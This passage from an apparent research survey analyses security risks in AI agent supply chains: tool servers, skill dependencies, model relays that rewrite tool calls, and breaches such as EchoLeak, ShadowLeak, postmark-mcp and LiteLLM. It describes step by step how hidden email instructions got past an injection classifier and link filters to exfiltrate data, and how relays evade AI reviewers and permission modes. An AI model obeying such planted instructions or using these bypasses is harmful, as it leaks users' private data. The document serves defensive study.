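Of the 464 servers that Petrel confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to test deployments, restarts and developers' laptops going offline. Some of the loss may be an artefact of scanning, since the number of confirmed servers varied greatly from run to run. Servers with the most serious ratings were more likely to remain, with 32 of 41 still answering.

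Because of this turnover, an office that approves a remote server is in effect approving an address, and the server at that address may change within the week. The turnover also makes repairs hard to confirm, since a server that disappears after a warning could have been fixed, abandoned or moved elsewhere with the same flaw.

Padilla's sample is small compared with the more than 21,000 MCP endpoints that Censys listed in May 2026. It also excludes servers that run on users' own machines, and these servers may be the majority. One person did all the checking, and Corvus has no published error rate. Earlier surveys were much larger but less detailed. The largest in Padilla's comparison examined 67,057 registry entries without contacting any live servers.

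### Weaknesses in server code

The source code of many tool servers is public, so researchers can check more servers for mistakes, though they learn less about each one. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code scanners on 222 Python projects, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. They found at least one recognized type of weakness in 191 projects, or 86.0%. The scanners produced 15,962 findings, and the most common type was missing authorization, at 30.4%.

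These findings show little more than that the matched patterns are present. The researchers used a language model to draft some of the search rules and refined them until they ran without errors, but a rule that runs without errors may still match code that has no real flaw. A missing login check may also be harmless in a server that runs only on the user's own machine, as MCP's designers first intended, because the operating system controls access there. The same code becomes dangerous when somebody puts the server on the open internet, as the owners of Padilla's servers had done.

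Kumar and colleagues rated 47.6% of the 191 projects as high risk and 18.3% as very high. These ratings are relative, because the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest project got 0 and the highest 100, then divided the range into five equal bands. A uniformly careful group of projects could therefore also have produced some "very high" ratings. The scores also depend on general-purpose databases of software weaknesses, which fit agents poorly. For example, the weakness closest to a confused deputy received only 5 points out of 100, and the researchers warn that this score may not capture its true risk.

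Their analysis of which weaknesses occur together is more useful. Of the projects with a weakness in how tools handle input, 87% also had one in access control or a related part of the protocol. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit the input weakness without being blocked. But the researchers did not test these combinations on running servers, so they have not shown that an attacker can use the weaknesses together.

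### What skills bring with them

A skill that looks like a single page of instructions can depend on a great deal of other people's work. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to map these dependencies in *Skills Are Not Islands*. They were able to download 1.43 million of the 1.64 million skills listed on June 6, 2026, in SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files on GitHub.

Their software searches each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for signs that it needs another skill, a software package or an external service such as a tool server or API. It follows skills and packages to their own dependencies, then records the result as a "SkillBOM", a bill of materials adapted to skills. The researchers tested the software on 500 skills they labelled by hand. It found 97% of the service dependencies, and 91% of those it reported were correct.

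External services were the most common kind of dependency, used directly by 22.25% of skills, while 15.48% used a software package and 8.92% used another skill. Authors rarely declare these dependencies. Only 1.40% of skills had a metadata field that could list them, and only 20.12% gave a version number. Names don't reliably identify a skill either, since 58.73% of skills share theirs with at least one other, usually one with different contents.

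A skill that reuses other skills can depend on many more packages than its own file lists. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names three other skills and no packages, but it depends on 1,754 packages through those three. Most skills have far fewer dependencies, and many have none. Among skills with dependencies, 22.42% acquire packages only through other skills, so someone reading the original file would not see those packages.

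Jia and colleagues then checked which skills could reach components with known or possible security problems.

| Component or pattern | Skills that reach it | Share that reach it only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers with publicly reported problems | 29 | 93.10% |
| Axios, a software package that attackers once compromised | 3,413 | 98.01% |
| Access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 72.91% |
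| Access to messaging or collaboration services | 303 | 53.14% |
| Text or code that resembles remote execution of a hostile program | 6,097 | 63.77% |
| Skills that security companies have reported as malicious | 194 | 13.40% |

The 93.10% in the first row, which has become a headline finding, represents 27 of 29 skills in a collection of 1.43 million. With so few cases, one widely reused skill can determine the percentage. The researchers describe one such skill, which still refers to a malicious tool server and which other skills in the same repository depend on. The finding supports the conclusion that when a skill does reach one of these servers, reading that skill alone will usually not reveal it, but it doesn't show that many skills reach them.

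The figure for Axios covers many more skills, but most of them are probably unharmed, because attackers compromised only particular releases of the package and the survey counts every skill that brings in Axios. Still, many installation instructions don't name a version, so a skill could pick up a compromised release if one were available at the time. The patterns in the table are even weaker evidence, since Jia and colleagues treat them as signals for an auditor and not as confirmed flaws.

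Skills already reported as malicious show the opposite pattern. Only 26 of the 194 affected skills reached a known malicious skill purely through a dependency, so direct inspection would have caught most of these cases. The researchers also checked by hand and found copies of known malicious skills still available in another author's repository, and they notified the developers. Removing the original from a registry does not remove these copies. The survey does not show how many people had installed the copies or whether any agent had run them.

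The software traces packages and skills as far as it can, but it records a service only by name. If the office's renewal-letter skill used a translation API, a SkillBOM would list that API but not the company that hosts it, the model that does the translating, or any relay that carries the customer's letter between them. Package registries publish what a package depends on, but service operators seldom have to disclose what their services depend on. The researchers found 319,013 skills that use a service directly, and for every one of them the list of outside parties is incomplete by an unknown amount.

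## Tests of relay services between agents and models

An assistant with no tools connected can still rely on an outside service for its model. Whoever runs the service at the model API's address decides what the agent does next, and many programs let the user change that address in the settings. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 applications most used with OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. A custom address would make sense for 25 of them, all interactive agents or front ends, and 23 of those 25 accepted either a custom address or the user's own key.

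Price explains much of the demand for relays. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracks relays that sell access to US models to developers in mainland China, the cheapest of which charges a median of 97.8% less than the official price. Some cheap access comes from free offers that the provider never meant anyone to resell. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API, 93.0% of them created in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. A relay that depends on such access could lose it without notice.

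### How a relay changes an action

A relay handles traffic in plain text between two encrypted connections, so it can change the model's answer before the agent receives it. The answer often contains text that explains the next step and a tool call that specifies it, and the agent's code acts on the tool call.

Suppose the model writes a tool call to send the haulage company its renewal letter. The relay can replace the recipient's address and pass on everything else unchanged. The altered call is still a valid call to a real tool, so the assistant's code runs it and sends the letter to the wrong person. On the next request, the relay can put the original address back into the conversation, so the model receives no sign of the change. The model's resistance to injected instructions doesn't prevent this, because the relay alters the call after the model has written it.

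If a relay alters a call, an explanation that doesn't match it might reveal the tampering. Luo and colleagues showed that the relay can avoid such a mismatch by sending the altered draft back to the same model, using the customer's own key, and having it rewrite the surrounding text to match the call.

Even an honest relay may write tool calls itself. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that Hou and colleagues traced, 210 convert a chatbot's ordinary text into tool calls. An agent on one of these routes acts on the relay's interpretation of what the model wrote.

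### Relays behind relays

A relay may forward requests to another relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The seller pools keys from a larger reseller. That reseller uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the company hosting the model. All four parties handle the traffic in plain text.

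The developer's agent can identify only the Taobao seller, because an encrypted connection identifies only the party at its other end. The seller can't tell whether an answer changed before reaching it. A developer who checks the seller's reputation or signs a contract with it still knows nothing about the companies behind the seller. Researchers who test a relay from the agent's end are also testing the whole chain behind it, so if a tool call comes back altered, they can't tell which relay altered it.

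### Rewritten commands and stolen credentials

In a study published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 428 relays. They bought access to 28 through the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the other 400, all free, from public communities. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language sources.

The researchers ran a coding agent through each relay on tasks that involved shell commands, software installation and file changes. They executed every returned tool call in an isolated environment that recorded network connections and file changes. They counted an injection only if the relay had rewritten a call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also let credentials for Amazon's cloud service pass through the relays and monitored whether anyone used them.

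| Behaviour observed | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under set conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional relays acted only after handling 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A short trial could have missed both. The count of nine injecting relays is therefore a minimum, since others may have had conditions that the tests never met.

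The number of relays that stole credentials is also a minimum, because an operator can copy a credential without using it. All 17 relays that used a stolen credential were free, but this is weak evidence that paid relays are safer. If paid relays misused credentials as often as free ones, a random sample of 28 paid relays would still include no relays that misused credentials about 30% of the time.

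### A leaked key and decoy relays

An honest operator can also lose control of a relay. Liu and colleagues cite the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, and they ran two experiments. In the first, they leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that relay operators use. Other people generated 100 million tokens with the key, and their traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether relay operators or unrelated people had used the key.

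The researchers then set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, and some people built them into working relay chains. The decoys then handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, which covered 398 projects or machines. In 401 of these sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

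The users in these sessions could not see that their traffic had reached the decoys. A hostile owner of the decoys could have sent altered commands to all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them (91%) no person would have had to approve the result. That share may not hold for coding agents in general, since people whose traffic ends up on a hijacked relay may be less careful than most.

### Twenty relays and no confirmed injection

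Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 paid relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten advertised lower prices than the official APIs, and the other ten advertised the same or higher prices. The researchers sent identical requests to the relays and the official APIs in October 2026, then repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later.

Researchers tested relay services for injected content by asking for code and setup instructions and searching the answers for packages, web addresses and commands that didn't belong there. Their software flagged 91 of the 3,332 responses. The researchers judged all 91 harmless, so they confirmed no injections.

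Other checks did find problems. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled them. One relay produced 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a placeholder tool that the requests declared but the model was not supposed to use. The official APIs returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round. A relay may have added the calls, a provider may have ignored the setting, or software may have made an error converting between formats. Whatever the cause, an agent needs its own code to block calls to disabled tools, because it can't rely on the relay to pass on the restriction or follow it.

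Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. On one question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. A fixed surplus of that size could come from several pages of hidden instructions added to the request or from altered accounting, and Wu and colleagues could not tell which. Hidden instructions would matter far more to an agent's operator than the added cost.

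The researchers could check the bill at only one of these five relays, which charged for the extra tokens. Most were cached tokens, which cost a tenth of that relay's normal rate, but the input charge for the 36-token question was still about 17 times what it would have been on the official count.

The researchers also asked factual and reasoning questions to see whether the relays' answers were as accurate as the official ones. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten for answers that differed from the official model's. One low-price relay answered 40.9% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. In the second round, a relay that charged the official price began giving some answers that treated the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded.

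Such results could be explained by the substitution of a cheaper model, hidden instructions or different settings. Substitution would matter for security because models differ widely in their resistance to attack, as Shaikh and Montaruli found with poisoned tool descriptions. An office that picks a resistant model could therefore lose that protection without noticing. Accuracy tests don't reliably detect substitution. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, their test detected it only 4.0% of the time.

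### Why the two tests found different things

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 28 paid and 400 free | 20 paid |
| Where they found them | Mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and English web searches |
| What they sent | Agent tasks with commands, installations and file changes | Separate questions and requests for code or setup help |
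| What they did with returned tool calls | Ran them in isolation | Never ran them |
| Planted credentials | Yes | No |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues found one injecting relay among 28 paid relays. If one in 28 were the true rate, a random sample of 20 would contain no injecting relays about half the time. Finding none among 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The 3,332 responses don't narrow that range much, because sending more requests to one relay doesn't show whether other relays inject.

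The two samples also came from different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, public prices, and payment by credit card or PayPal with a deposit of at most $15. These rules excluded many of the informal resellers and all the free relays that made up most of the earlier sample. Neither sample was random, so neither supports an estimate for relays in general.

The requests in the later test also gave a hostile relay less to exploit, because they contained no credentials, long conversations or real tools. A relay that rewrites only the installation commands in tool calls would have had nothing to rewrite. Each round included about 185 requests per relay and model, enough to outlast a 50-request delay, but they didn't resemble the requests of an unattended agent working on a Rust project. Wu and colleagues consider their result compatible with the attacks that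 Liu and colleagues found, and warn against pooling the two sets of rates.

### What coding agents did with altered answers

An altered tool call does harm only if the agent carries it out. Liu and colleagues built a hostile relay and found that at least 99.6% of its altered calls reached four agent frameworks in valid form. None of the frameworks checked where the calls came from, but a permission prompt or an isolated environment could have stopped them.

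*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026, followed altered tool calls through to execution. The researchers recorded model answers while coding agents worked on real software bugs, then replayed the recordings with one answer changed so that normal variation between runs would not affect the results. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and tampering with the software supply chain. They tried every call on three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

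The relay replaced the answer, added a malicious call to it, rewrote the explanation to match the malicious call, or regenerated the answer from a blend of genuine and malicious versions. The four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked none of the malicious calls in any of these conditions when running in their most autonomous modes.

The researchers tested ten permission modes across the four agents, including more restrictive ones, and the block rate was 0% in all ten. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, so a call that the relay adds afterwards still runs. Some modes have an AI system review risky actions, but the review request went through the same relay. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions, so these results don't show how often a person would catch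 an altered call.

The block rate also stayed at 0% across all four underlying models. The rate of completed tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. These figures are a poor guide to performance on other software because they come from three tasks, with one run for each combination. The 0% block rate is more informative because it reflects a missing check in the agents rather than an unlucky choice of tasks.

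### Filters on the agent's side

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. The first is a policy gate, which lets the agent download only from approved sites and install only approved packages. The gate blocked all 1,000 simulated attacks, but it also blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, by hosting the hostile code on an approved site or placing a script on the machine beforehand.

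Anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features, caught 89.0% of plain injections but only 50.0% of injections that swapped a package for one with a similar name. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third defence keeps a permanent log of requests and responses. After an incident, the log can show which sessions a bad relay handled, but it doesn't block anything.

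A similar list of approved sites and packages did much worse in the July experiment, mostly because the attacks were different. Liu and colleagues' simulated attacks all used an unlisted site or package, which is what the gate checks for. Many of the 400 calls in the July experiment used neither, such as those that wrote a subtle bug into a file. The July researchers also tried four AI models as reviewers, this time over direct connections that bypassed the relay.

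| How the relay altered the answer | Blocked by approved list | Blocked by weakest AI reviewer | Blocked by strongest AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced it | 34.9% | 49.9% | 64.4% |
| Added a malicious call | 44.1% | 40.3% | 51.1% |
| Also rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5% | 51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole answer | 30.8% | 39.1% | 50.8% |

Between 9% and 53% of the calls that the AI reviewers blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer and the attack. Calls to edit an existing file, which made up 49 of the 400 attacks, never triggered a review. An office that has a direct connection for the reviewer could also consider using it for the agent, though this may cost too much because the agent makes far more requests.

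Some alterations would be hard for any reviewer to spot. Luo and colleagues had a relay make small changes to bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security check. In those cases, a developer would have seen a sensible explanation and passing tests.

A provider's signature would show whether the model wrote a tool call, whereas a filter can only check whether the call looks dangerous. Luo and colleagues built a version in which the provider signs only the part of the answer that the agent acts on, so the relay can still read what it needs to forward the traffic. It rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to response times. The scheme works only if providers adopt it, and it wouldn't stop a relay from copying what the relay reads. Xie and colleagues propose putting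 the relay inside hardware that can prove which software is running.

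## Reported breaches and disclosed flaws

Incident reports describe how an attacker first gained access, which most experiments assume, and the damage to real products and sometimes real companies. Five cases have enough published detail to trace from start to finish. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were researchers' demonstrations against commercial assistants. The postmark-mcp package, the break-in at Vercel and the compromise of LiteLLM were real attacks.

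### EchoLeak (demonstration, 2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a stranger could make it leak this material by sending the employee one email. Ravia (2025) announced the finding for Aim in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later reconstructed the attack from public material in *EchoLeak*, but did not reproduce it themselves.

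The attack began with an email, which any outsider could send. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier meant to detect instructions aimed at Copilot, but the researchers worded theirs as a request to the human reader, and the classifier let the email through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and combined them into one input, and the model followed the email's instructions.

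The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, since Copilot could not send mail on its own. The instructions made Copilot write the most sensitive details it found into a web address inside its answer. Microsoft's software stripped outside links from answers but missed links written in an alternative way. The researchers then presented the link as an image, which the chat window loads without a click. The window could load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The researchers sent the request through that service, and the data reached their server.

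Like Copilot, the Teams service acted as a confused deputy. It used its approved status on behalf of an outsider, although nobody had injected instructions into it. The employee would have had little chance of noticing, because the email told Copilot not to mention it and the only visible trace was something like a broken image.

Any data Copilot could access could have leaked. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this included chat histories, Teams conversations and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. Aim's Adir Gruss told the publication that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence any customers had been attacked.

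Aim privately reported the flaw to Microsoft, which ended the risk by repairing its own servers in May 2025. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and it was well placed to check because stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI system in commercial use, but the only known leaks are the researchers' own. The flaw remained open for about four months after Aim found it, and for an unknown time before that.

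### ShadowLeak (demonstration, 2025)

A few months later, researchers at another security company, Radware, achieved much the same result against ChatGPT. *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes a user who has connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and allows it to browse the web. The attacker sends this user a normal-looking email with instructions hidden in tiny type or white-on-white text. When the user asks ChatGPT to summarize the day's mail, the agent reads the instructions, collects names, addresses and other details from recent messages, and opens a web address with those details attached, so the site's owner can read them.

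The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for long research tasks, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*. The hidden text told the agent that it had full authorization, conveyed urgency, and told it to try again if it failed. Radware reports that a simple version worked about half the time and that one styled as an urgent HR compliance check did considerably better. Radware does not give the number of attempts.

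In EchoLeak, the employee's own Outlook or Teams window loaded the image, so a firm that monitored its network had some chance of seeing the request. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers opened the address. The firm's network carried only an employee's request for a summary and the summary itself, so only the provider could have told whether an attack had taken place. Radware concludes that the firm would have had no evidence at its own network boundary, and that restricting the web addresses its staff could reach would not have helped.

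Access to a mailbox and the web was enough for the theft. The mailbox contained both the hostile text and the private data, and the data left through web browsing. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but SecurityWeek reports that the same feature could also read from Google Drive, Dropbox, Outlook, GitHub and other services.

Radware notified OpenAI of the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opened, but Radware's Zvika Babo found a way to leak data with unaltered ones. An email could still direct the agent after the first fix, so the researchers needed only a new way to extract data. Babo reported the second flaw, ZombieAgent, in September and also showed how an attacker could continue the leak in later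 conversations. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. None of these accounts names a victim.

### postmark-mcp (real attack, 2025)

Postmark is a service that programs use to send email. A developer published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and people connected it to their AI assistants. Postmark was not involved with the package and had never published its own tool server on npm. According to the security company Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public GitHub repository.

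The package's familiar name gave users a reason to install it, and they had reason to keep it because for 15 versions it did only what it advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. As in the later experiments by Kan and colleagues on tool updates, the tool still reported success, and users saw nothing unusual.

As far as published accounts show, the package took only outgoing mail, although its code could have done much more. The stolen mail could have included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

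Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It counted 1,500 downloads a week, then guessed that 20% of them represented organizations that used the tool and that each of those 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents this estimate as a guess. If the share in use were anywhere from 5% to 50%, the range would widen to between 750 and 37,500 emails a day. Weekly downloads are also a poor count of users, because automated systems may download a package repeatedly for one user, and people who installed it earlier don't appear in the current week's figure.

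Koi's scanning software flagged the change in behaviour. Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply, and the developer then deleted the package from npm. Koi holds the developer responsible partly because the receiving address used a domain that appeared to be another of the developer's projects. Deleting the package prevented new installations, but existing ones would keep copying mail until their owners removed them. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their mail logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

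### Vercel and Context.ai (real attack, 2026)

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. It traced the break-in to Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used (Vercel, 2026).

Context.ai's *Security Update* (April 19, 2026) describes AI Office Suite, a consumer product released in June 2025 in which AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through a connection that another company provided. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included Context.ai.

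The intruder got into the cloud servers that Context.ai rented from Amazon and probably copied some users' access tokens there. Context.ai says the intruder then appears to have used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds staff email and files. Vercel describes this step as a takeover of an employee's Workspace account. From there, the intruder reached the employee's account on Vercel's platform and then the company's internal systems.

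Those systems held customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs, often including passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The intruder decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" whatever they contain. Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, tokens and database credentials among them as potentially exposed.

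Vercel at first identified what it called a limited subset of affected customers, and later a small number of additional accounts, but gave no totals. With GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, it confirmed that the intruder had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Tampered packages could have spread the attack to many more companies.

Vercel points to a broader compromise of Context.ai's application, which could have affected hundreds of users at many organizations. Context.ai says Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant an outside product wide access to company data. Both accounts can be true, and either company could have stopped the attack.

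Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the servers. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, from Vercel and its own further investigation. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. Vercel completed its repairs and closed the incident on October 16.

The security company Trend Micro first dated the compromise of Context.ai to about June 2024, 22 months before Vercel's disclosure, and marked the date as confirmed. It later changed the date to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. Vercel's bulletin gives no start date, and Context.ai says only that it stopped the intrusion in March. The later date fits better, because AI Office Suite did not exist until June 2025. The date matters because 22 months without detection would suggest that monitoring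 failed completely, while two months would suggest that it worked slowly and missed the tokens.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

Chowdhary (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through outside software in under 12 hours. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, that the agents had reached no customer conversations, model code or model weights, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

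### LiteLLM (real attack, 2026)

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects programs to models from many companies. Some firms run it as their own relay. Others install it as a library or get it as part of an agent framework or tool server, often without knowing they depend on it.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project believes the compromise originated in Trivy, a scanner it used to check its own software for security flaws.

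The attack on Trivy had begun weeks earlier. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a badly configured automated process in Trivy's GitHub project. On March 19, the group used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on. As a result, even projects set to use a specific old version by its label could receive the malicious code.

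Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the Trivy compromise reached LiteLLM, which they run as chief executive and chief technology officer. The project's build system fetched Trivy without pinning its version. It ran every step, from testing to publication, in one shared environment that also held long-lived publishing credentials. They believe that the compromised scanner read those credentials while checking the software, and that the attackers then used them to publish their own releases.

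The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The malicious code was not in the project's public source on GitHub, so a user who read that source before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. The code searched the user's machine for passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers could also have read and changed the agent traffic of any firm that used the software as its relay, although LiteLLM describes only the theft of credentials.

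The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's hosted service or its official container image (the relay bundled with everything it needs). The image fixes the version of each component. People who requested the latest version of LiteLLM were exposed, as were those who installed another package that requested it. In *LiteLLM Hack*, Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's finding that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them did not have version limits that would have excluded the malicious releases.

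The published figures disagree about how long the two versions were available.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Hnyk, cited by Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The figures in the last row, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), are probably the most reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The two download counts cover different periods, which is enough to explain the gap between them. PyPI estimates from the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

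A user's exposure depended on how often they installed the newest version. A machine that did so once a week, at a random moment, had about a 1.5% chance of hitting PyPI's window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. The chance was about 11% for a machine that did so daily, and one that did so every hour was certain to hit the window. Automated build systems, which often hold publishing credentials, tend to install software most frequently.

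Download counts do not measure how many companies were affected or how badly. One company's build system might account for dozens of downloads, while a single download could expose every credential that a company kept on the machine. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, is one confirmed victim. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), but that is the company's own description and not a count.

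An extortion group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan reports that the group claimed up to four terabytes, while Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim, and Nolan writes that it was not immediately clear how the group had obtained the data. It is plausible but unproven that the group obtained it through the malicious package.

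A bug in the attackers' code helped expose them. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, it started new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Twelve more followed, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report.

By then the attackers had new credentials. PyPI describes a cycle in which they steal publishing tokens from developers' machines, use them to corrupt more packages, and collect more tokens from the people who install those packages. On March 27, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. The earlier calculation about distant suppliers assumed, for illustration, that a compromise had a one-in-ten chance of spreading across each link. This campaign suggests that the chance can be much higher when attackers search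 specifically for credentials that give them access to the next link.

### Rates and undetected cases

An office cannot calculate its own probability of a takeover from these five well-documented incidents. A rate requires a full count of attacks and a count of the services that attackers could have taken over in the same period, and the incidents provide neither. They show that such chains can be completed, and how, but they would look much the same whether one agent in a hundred was breached each year or one in a million.

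Commercial interests also influence which cases become public. Aim, Radware and Koi all sell security products, and each presented its discovery as the first of its kind. A company gains little attention for finding yet another malicious tool server, so a lack of later headlines would not show that such attacks had stopped. Victims, by contrast, may have to notify their customers but gain little by publishing exact numbers, and Vercel published none.

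Some attacks are easier to detect than others. Koi could detect the change in postmark-mcp because the package was public and anyone could compare its versions. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a machine. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed better-written code. That is probably an overstatement, since researchers regularly scan PyPI packages, but discovery might well have taken longer than 79 minutes. If a remote tool server had copied the emails that postmark-mcp copied, but on the supplier's own machines, neither a public package nor a crash would have revealed it.

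While searching its logs for further victims of the April incident, Vercel also found a small number of customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to that incident and did not appear to have originated on Vercel's systems. Context.ai's first investigation had missed the stolen tokens, even with professional help. Published cases are therefore a minimum, and the number of unpublished ones is unknown.

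### Whether the attackers needed AI

All five cases involve AI products, but a language model did not play the same part in each.

| Case | Part played by AI | Could the same route work without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The model obeyed the email, chose the data and wrote the link | No |
| ShadowLeak | The agent obeyed the email, chose the data and opened the address | No |
| postmark-mcp | An assistant called the tool | Yes, through any program that sent mail with the package |
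| Vercel | An AI product held the stolen token | Yes, through any product with the same permissions |
| LiteLLM | The package connects programs to models | Yes, as with telnyx |

Only the two demonstrations depended on a model following hostile text. The intruders in the three real attacks used stolen credentials, malicious code or both, so a model more resistant to such text would have made no difference. An office that judged its risk by confirmed damage alone would spend money on protecting access tokens and updating software before addressing injected instructions.

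The evidence for that priority is weaker than it looks in the table, because attacks through content are also the hardest to detect. Malicious packages leave files behind, and stolen tokens leave entries in login records. The victim of an attack like ShadowLeak would have seen a normal summary of the day's mail. The real attacks may therefore differ from the demonstrations partly because some attacks are harder for investigators to find. Google's scan found few advanced injections on public web pages, but it did not cover private mailboxes.

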